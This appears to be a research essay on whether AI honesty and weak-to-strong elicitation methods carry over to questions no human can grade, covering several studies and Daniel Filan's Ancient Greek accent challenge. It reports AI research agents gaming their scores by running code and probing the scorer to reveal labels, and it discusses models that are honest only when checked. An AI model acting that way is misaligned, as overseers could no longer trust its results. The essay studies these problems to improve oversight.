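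More labels may not help even without a sudden break. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods: training a strong model on weak labels, and label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples and then produces new labels itself. In the paper's mathematical framework, both leave an error that no amount of data removes. The paper also describes an idealised procedure that converges on the right answers by undoing the distortion in the weak labels. This procedure is probably impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but it shows that, in this framework, the available information is enough to find the right answers and current methods fail to use it. A disappointing trend may therefore be due more to the method than to the problem itself.

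### Training with a description of the evaluator

Developers could also widen the gap in the quality of oversight. Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues tested on one-digit sums, is based on this idea. The developers hope that a model trained with descriptions of flawed evaluators will learn how its answers should depend on the description, and so respond well to a better evaluator than any in its training.

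In a test on political writing, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a label in each prompt naming the position. They then asked for responses under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and another language model judged whether the responses to opposite sides of an issue were even-handed. The model scored 64.8 percent, compared with 49.8 percent when trained without labels and 49.4 percent when the labels were shuffled so that they no longer matched the responses. The result with shuffled labels shows that the improvement came from what the labels meant, not from the extra text.

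Before training on biased responses, the original model scored 82 percent. The label therefore recovered some of the even-handedness that training had removed. The model already had plenty of text from which to learn what "unbiased" means, but it would have much less for a label such as "an evaluator who knows things no human knows". A best-human simulator might treat that evaluator as an unusually good expert.

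The arithmetic test, in which the model judges a user's sum, comes closer to the problem of wrong labels. If the sum is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing with the user, where s measures how suggestible the evaluator is. During training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and Harris and colleagues then asked the model to answer for an evaluator with s = 0. It accepted 21.6 percent of the wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent for the model trained without descriptions. It also accepted more wrong sums when the description implied a more suggestible evaluator, as expected if it had learned to use the descriptions.

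The model did have to go beyond the evaluators it had trained with. But whenever s was below 1, telling the truth got a higher reward than agreeing, so part of the training range rewarded honesty about wrong sums. People cannot provide such examples for questions on which every evaluator is wrong. A stricter test would keep s above 1 throughout training, so that agreeing with the user always got the higher reward, and then check whether the model told the truth when the evaluator had s = 0. If it did, that would be much better evidence that a model can learn from flawed evaluators how to answer a sound one.

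### What makes good answers carry over

Christiano proposed in 2021 to find out what governs honest generalization and then ask whether "questions humans can't answer" differ in that respect. This approach doesn't need a label-free method or a smooth trend. For example, if harder sentences cause trouble only because they use rarer words, then a question in ordinary words should cause no trouble, even if nobody can answer it.

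The experiments so far suggest that one likely cause is that the model already has what it needs to answer. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in a simplified setting that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the harder ones, which the teacher cannot capture, from its own pretraining. They also showed that a student can outperform its teacher without knowing more, either because it compensates for a teacher that fitted its own data too closely or because its training includes constraints that suit the task better.

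In the automated search for weak-to-strong methods, Wen and colleagues took two methods that their AI agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to checking mathematics and computer code, changing only the settings. One worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. It failed on code because it relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code. In this case the subject mattered because it affected the quality of those answers, which researchers can measure, at least where they have an answer key.

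Whether results carry over may also depend on the kind of report. Christiano thought that a translation of a model's internal vocabulary into ordinary language was more likely to carry over than good decisions. People could then use the translated facts to judge the decisions. He also suggested testing whether varied training helps, for instance whether training on many kinds of questions about eighth-grade sentences makes a model more reliable on college-level sentences.

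There is good reason to expect tests with known answers to be informative, because human ignorance can affect a network only through something that reaches the training process, such as the text, the labels, the choice of questions or how experimenters choose between methods. Researchers can vary each of these. For example, they can leave answers out of the text or supply labels with predictable errors. If varying them has no effect, it is harder to explain why a model would answer differently just because no human knows the answer.

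The best reply is that a capable model might infer whether anyone can check its answer. Its behaviour can then depend on whether an answer key exists, as with the reporter that tells the truth only when somebody will be able to check. The models in most of these experiments probably had little reason to make that inference, so the results are weak evidence about a model that does make it. An experimenter could train a model to expect checking on some questions and not on others, then secretly grade both, but a model capable enough to detect the secret grading would know that an answer key existed.

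### Removing the differences one at a time

In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues turned this approach into a research programme. They recommend that researchers list every known difference between their experiment and the problem they care about, along with the assumptions their conclusions need. Researchers should remove the differences where they can and check how much the results change, which is called sensitivity analysis. If results hardly change under many different assumptions, there is more reason to expect them to hold for superhuman models.

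In two of the paper's own experiments, students still recovered about half of the gap when they were image networks that had never seen a label, but almost none of it when each question included the supervisor's verdict. Imitation saliency therefore looks more urgent to study than pretraining leakage, although the comparison is imperfect because the image experiment also changed the subject and the type of network.

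Burns and colleagues list other assumptions besides these two differences. These include that a model fresh from pretraining is not already deceiving its developers in pursuit of long-term goals, that concepts such as honesty will be natural to future models, and that the methods will either survive heavy optimization or not need to. To test directly whether the methods survive optimization, they propose training another model to score well according to the one that learned from weak labels.

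They also recommend methods that are incidentally useful today, such as a way to align GPT-4 using only supervision from a model at the level of GPT-3. If a technique never helps with current models, something may be wrong with the experiments that supported it. The error-correcting method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model failed this check, although they suspected that they had not drawn out the model's preferences properly. Passing the check is not enough either, because a technique can be useful now but rely on human knowledge that will later be missing.

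Changing one difference at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A model that has read the answers might not imitate its labelers because the truth is so easy to find, and a model that has not read them might give true answers because it predicts people poorly. Each experiment would then look reassuring even if a model that had not read the answers but predicted people well copied its labelers every time. Testing every combination of five differences would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of an experiment, but researchers could test this pair with four, by training models with and without the answers in their text and giving each kind labels that are easy or hard to predict.

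## Whether failures carry over better than successes

A common view is that failures on gradeable questions are easier to interpret than successes. If a method can't get a model to report what experts know, it seems unlikely to get one to report what nobody knows. But a success may depend on advantages that only gradeable questions have.

This view assumes that gradeable questions are at least as easy for the method as ungradeable ones in every respect that matters. If they are, any method that works beyond human knowledge will also pass the test, so a method that fails it can be discarded.

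An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a method works beyond human knowledge, and then tests it on a gap where the answers can be graded.

| Test | Chance of passing if the method works | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Probability that it works, after a pass | Probability that it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
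| Easy | 0.95 | 0.6 | 40% | 5% |
| Easy, but some good methods fail it | 0.7 | 0.6 | 33% | 24% |
| Hard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% | 12.5% |

The common view that failures carry over better than successes holds for an easy test, where a failure nearly rules the method out and a pass changes little. If good methods sometimes fail such a test for unrelated reasons, neither result is strong evidence. Success is the stronger evidence when the test is hard and bad methods rarely pass it. Whether failures carry over better therefore has to be checked for each test.

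### When the test is harder than the real task

Gradeable questions are often easier because the model may have read the answers, may be bad at imitating its labelers, and usually has the concepts that the questions use. But experimenters tend to work with small models, which can make a good method look bad. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models in their automated search. They attribute the failures to the models' limited abilities and think the same ideas might work on more capable models.

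A test can also make the human answer compete with the true one more strongly than it otherwise would. Burns and colleagues did this on purpose by including the supervisor's answer in every question. People have no opinion about the shape of a protein that nobody has studied, so a model has no confident human answer to imitate. A method that fails when the prompt contains a wrong answer might still work for a question about that protein.

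Sometimes the experiment is at fault. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues noticed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the prompts in the original work on internal coherence maximization ended with a space. In Llama models' training text, a phrase rarely ends that way unless a number follows. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt contained only the question, and more when it included examples with random labels.

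Successes can be accidental too. Wen and colleagues' AI agents found several ways to raise their scores without getting a strong model to report anything. On mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. On code, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels for the questions they were least sure about. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Nobody can run a program or query a score for a question that nothing can check, so a high score that depended on either would be no evidence of success on such questions.

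### Taking the conveniences away

Because their simple methods succeeded, Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that coming close to a small set of correct labels on ordinary datasets "is not a very high bar". Mostly the same group then built harder datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets are convenient in three ways: no feature of the examples is more prominent to the model than truth, about half of the training examples are true, and the model can give a definite answer to every question.

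Real tasks may offer none of this. Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless code to learn from, and some research questions are too vague or too hard for the model to answer.

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A method could learn from unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both. The unsupervised methods included CCS and another probe, which follows the main direction of variation in the activations. They also included bootstrapped prompting, which puts the model's own earlier labels in its prompt. The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

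To test the effect of prominent features, the researchers showed the 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Odd punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2.

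Another dataset consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, which are unrelated in this data. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. These results are more worrying than the earlier ones with "Banana" and "Shed", because the competing feature was already in the data and the prompt named the correct one.

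Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training data using sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious sequences, an AI system downloads and runs dummy malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 for ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those examples, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

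If every solution in the training set is wrong, subtracting the averages, as CCS does, should remove the information about truth along with the information about which answer came last. Yet on mathematics problems CCS unexpectedly did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set. With only right solutions it did significantly worse, as the researchers had expected. So an argument that a method must fail can be wrong, just like an argument that it must succeed.

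For the last dataset, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give the opinions middling scores and keep its extreme scores for the mathematics. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ is the average of each. If the two averages are equal, Var(G) is 4 and Var(P) is 1, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If both variances are 4, it is 0.5. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically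 liberal answers as correct.

### Two attempted remedies

One of Canavan and colleagues' two ideas for doing better was to train a single probe, using the CCS loss for the hard examples and correct labels for the easy ones. The unlabelled examples might show which features are prominent in the hard task, and the easy labels might exclude the irrelevant ones.

The other approach was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. In one version, the program added probes one at a time and reversed a new probe's answers if they differed from the earlier probes' combined answers on more than half of the examples. In another, the program gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy labelled task.

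Some of these combinations helped. Committees built from the main directions of variation were the only methods whose answers about factual accuracy did not match political leaning more closely than accuracy, but they had the same problem with toxic comments. No technique tested performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

The tests made success easier in two ways, which makes the failures more convincing. The researchers used correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", and they read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. But they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. Some of the data was also artificial. Mathematics and political opinion look so different that some probes mainly learned to tell them apart, which might be harder with a real mixture of answerable and unanswerable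 questions.

Like everyone else, Canavan and colleagues graded the methods against known answers. They warn that a method could pass all their tests and still run into an unforeseen difficulty. If developers used it to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, it might fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

Failures also turn up in ordinary use. In April 2026 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who had been learning Ancient Greek for about a week, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an exercise from the third chapter of his textbook. The task was to fill in the blanks in a short passage from a list of words. The model got some of the accents wrong.

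Greek accents depend partly on the neighbouring words. Ἑλληνικός, meaning "Greek", has an acute accent on its last vowel when it stands alone, but the accent becomes grave in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος, "Greek word". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others. Filan was fairly sure it had the knowledge, because it got every accent right when he translated the passage into English and asked it to translate it back. It would also correct itself after several hints, but he could give those only because he knew what was wrong.

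He challenged people who knew no Greek to get a correct passage out of the model. They could give it textbooks, or even have it teach them the language, but they could not learn Greek from anywhere else. The answers were not online. He later offered a prize of 100 dollars and a textbook.

A little over 20 people sent in attempts, and none of those using Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most asked the model to check its work, or generated many versions and asked it to choose the best. Filan's impression was that these attempts were worse on average than what the model produced when he simply gave it the exercise. One person spent about $100 on a team of AI agents, which also got it wrong. The model hardly ever identified accents as something to check, so the extra checking went into other things.

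Filan suspected that the model was writing like an English speaker learning Greek, and such learners find these rules hard. That would make it a kind of human simulator, although nobody had trained it on wrong answers to this exercise. He did not know how to test the idea.

A more ordinary explanation comes from one reader, who thought the natural way to fill in a blank was to copy the word unchanged from the list. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require changes to the words, and that the model already changed some of the accents. But if the reader was even partly right, some of the failure came from misunderstanding the task, as Christiano's readers had feared with "tone".

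### A failure that the next model removed

A little over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise on the first attempt. Filan initially missed this because the model had failed when he tried it without properly turning on the setting that lets it reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved the exercise, with a slightly reformatted word list.

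The failed attempts are still evidence against the strategies that people used. Opus 4.7 succeeded without those strategies, so its success is not evidence that asking a model to check its own work is a good way to find out what it knows. But the failures no longer support a prediction that models will keep getting this kind of question wrong.

It isn't clear why the newer model did better. Filan guessed that it might divide Greek text into more convenient pieces, and that it was more capable in general. A reader compared how the two models divide Greek words and found almost no difference. Opus 4.7 was also better at noticing wrong vowel-length marks in Latin, so it may have become better at such marks in old languages. In that case, its success is mostly evidence of greater skill, and only weak evidence that it is better at reporting what it already knows.

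Whether a more capable model will repeat a failure depends partly on the cause. It may well succeed where an earlier model failed to apply what it knew, and Filan said that the episode helped him understand why some people expect progress in capabilities to solve such problems. But if the earlier model failed because it imitated people, a more capable one might imitate them better. Filan also needed an exercise he could grade to know that the problem had gone away. If a question can't be graded, nobody can tell whether a new model has fixed the old one's mistake or made it more convincingly.

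### What a negative result counts against

When Christiano proposed the French experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he predicted that telling people what they want to hear would eventually be a severe problem, but not yet for models like GPT-3. If honesty failed to carry over in such a model, he would therefore suspect more mundane causes, which researchers could study right away. If it carried over well, he would conclude that the human simulator was the main remaining reason for pessimism. Neither result would have shown whether later models would become human simulators.

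In the discussion of the post, the critic who expected a negative result distinguished two kinds of optimism. Optimists about generalization hope to train a model on questions people can judge and then trust its answers to the rest. Optimists about scalable oversight hope AI will help people judge more questions themselves by summarizing the arguments on each side, finding evidence people can evaluate, and breaking hard questions into easier ones. With enough help, there might be few or no questions that people always get wrong. The critic thought a negative result would count against optimism about generalization but not about oversight, and Christiano agreed.

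Christiano also usually had oversight in mind, but he thought it would be inadequate in some cases. He expected a realistic approach to use generalization where it works and give overseers the resulting facts. For example, if a model reliably reported what was happening now, overseers could use its reports to judge harder claims. A negative result would deprive them of that help and so weaken oversight somewhat.

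Christiano and one reader also discussed how bad a result must be to count as negative. The reader imagined a model that gives convincing wrong answers 10 percent of the time when trained on correct answers about tone, and 17 percent of the time when trained only to sound plausible. Christiano would tentatively call that a negative result, though he cared more about how the difference changed as models grew. He wanted a method meant to work at any level of ability to produce answers that reflect everything the system knows. By that standard, a student model that recovers 80 percent of the performance gap has failed, even though it may be very useful.

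The critic thought researchers had already seen relevant failures. Models trained to satisfy careless raters had learned to give plausible but wrong answers. Christiano didn't think anyone had seriously tried to prevent this, for instance by asking several questions about the same text and checking whether the answers agreed. He thought the failure of a weak check was very different from the failure of a determined attempt. The critic conceded that nobody had really tried, but still counted the failures as evidence.

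Christiano also replied to the argument that weak models may generalise poorly but stronger ones will do better. He argued that a lack of understanding would not explain a failure in his experiment, since the model already uses the skills being tested. Researchers could also make today's models more like the expected future ones by adding more varied questions to the training data. He was sceptical of anyone who accepted that current models generalise poorly from a few kinds of question but expected later ones to do well just because they were smarter.

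Christiano's reply was about training on neighbouring kinds of question, which the Greek exercise did not involve. Its success with only a smarter model therefore seems to be weak evidence for his opponents. Repeating the French experiment on a series of increasingly capable models would be a better test. If the accuracy gap between models trained with and without tone labels shrank steadily, his opponents would have a much stronger case.

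Jiaxin Wen, first author of both the work on internal coherence maximization and the automated search, has argued that unsupervised and weakly supervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". The results of Canavan and colleagues make it harder to believe that existing methods are already good enough, but they don't contradict Wen's claim, because a better method might pass.

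### Ruling out claims and ranking methods

Both kinds of optimist can use gradeable gaps to refute general claims. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method finds the truth whatever else the model represents, whether or not gradeable questions are easier. The political statements are such a counterexample for most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried. Truth might still be the most prominent feature in some set of ungradeable questions, but a developer would need to know that before relying on the method, and there is no obvious way to find out from the unlabelled questions.

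Gradeable gaps can also help rank the methods that remain, though the evidence that rankings carry over is thin. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives scores for the two methods that Wen and colleagues moved from chat preferences to mathematics and code. On mathematics, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 and the runner-up 0.75. On code, the best method fell to 0.47, and the runner-up made performance worse. The order stayed the same in all three subjects, but the best method's lead varied a great deal.

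Methods' rankings were less stable in the tests by Canavan and colleagues. The easy-to-hard probe was the best method for spotting malicious commands with the larger model but a poor one with the smaller. The committees that worked for political leaning failed for toxicity. A method's worst result across varied tests may therefore be a better guide than its average, since nobody knows which test the ungradeable questions will resemble.

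Discussing the work by Shrivastava and colleagues, one of the researchers said that to be persuasive, the technique would have to solve 90 percent of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without seeming to exploit some difference between the tests and reality. The researcher would then be keen to use it wherever solving 90 percent of the problem helps. A method that doesn't work would have trouble passing tests its inventors had never seen, so passing them would be much stronger evidence than another good score on an ordinary dataset.
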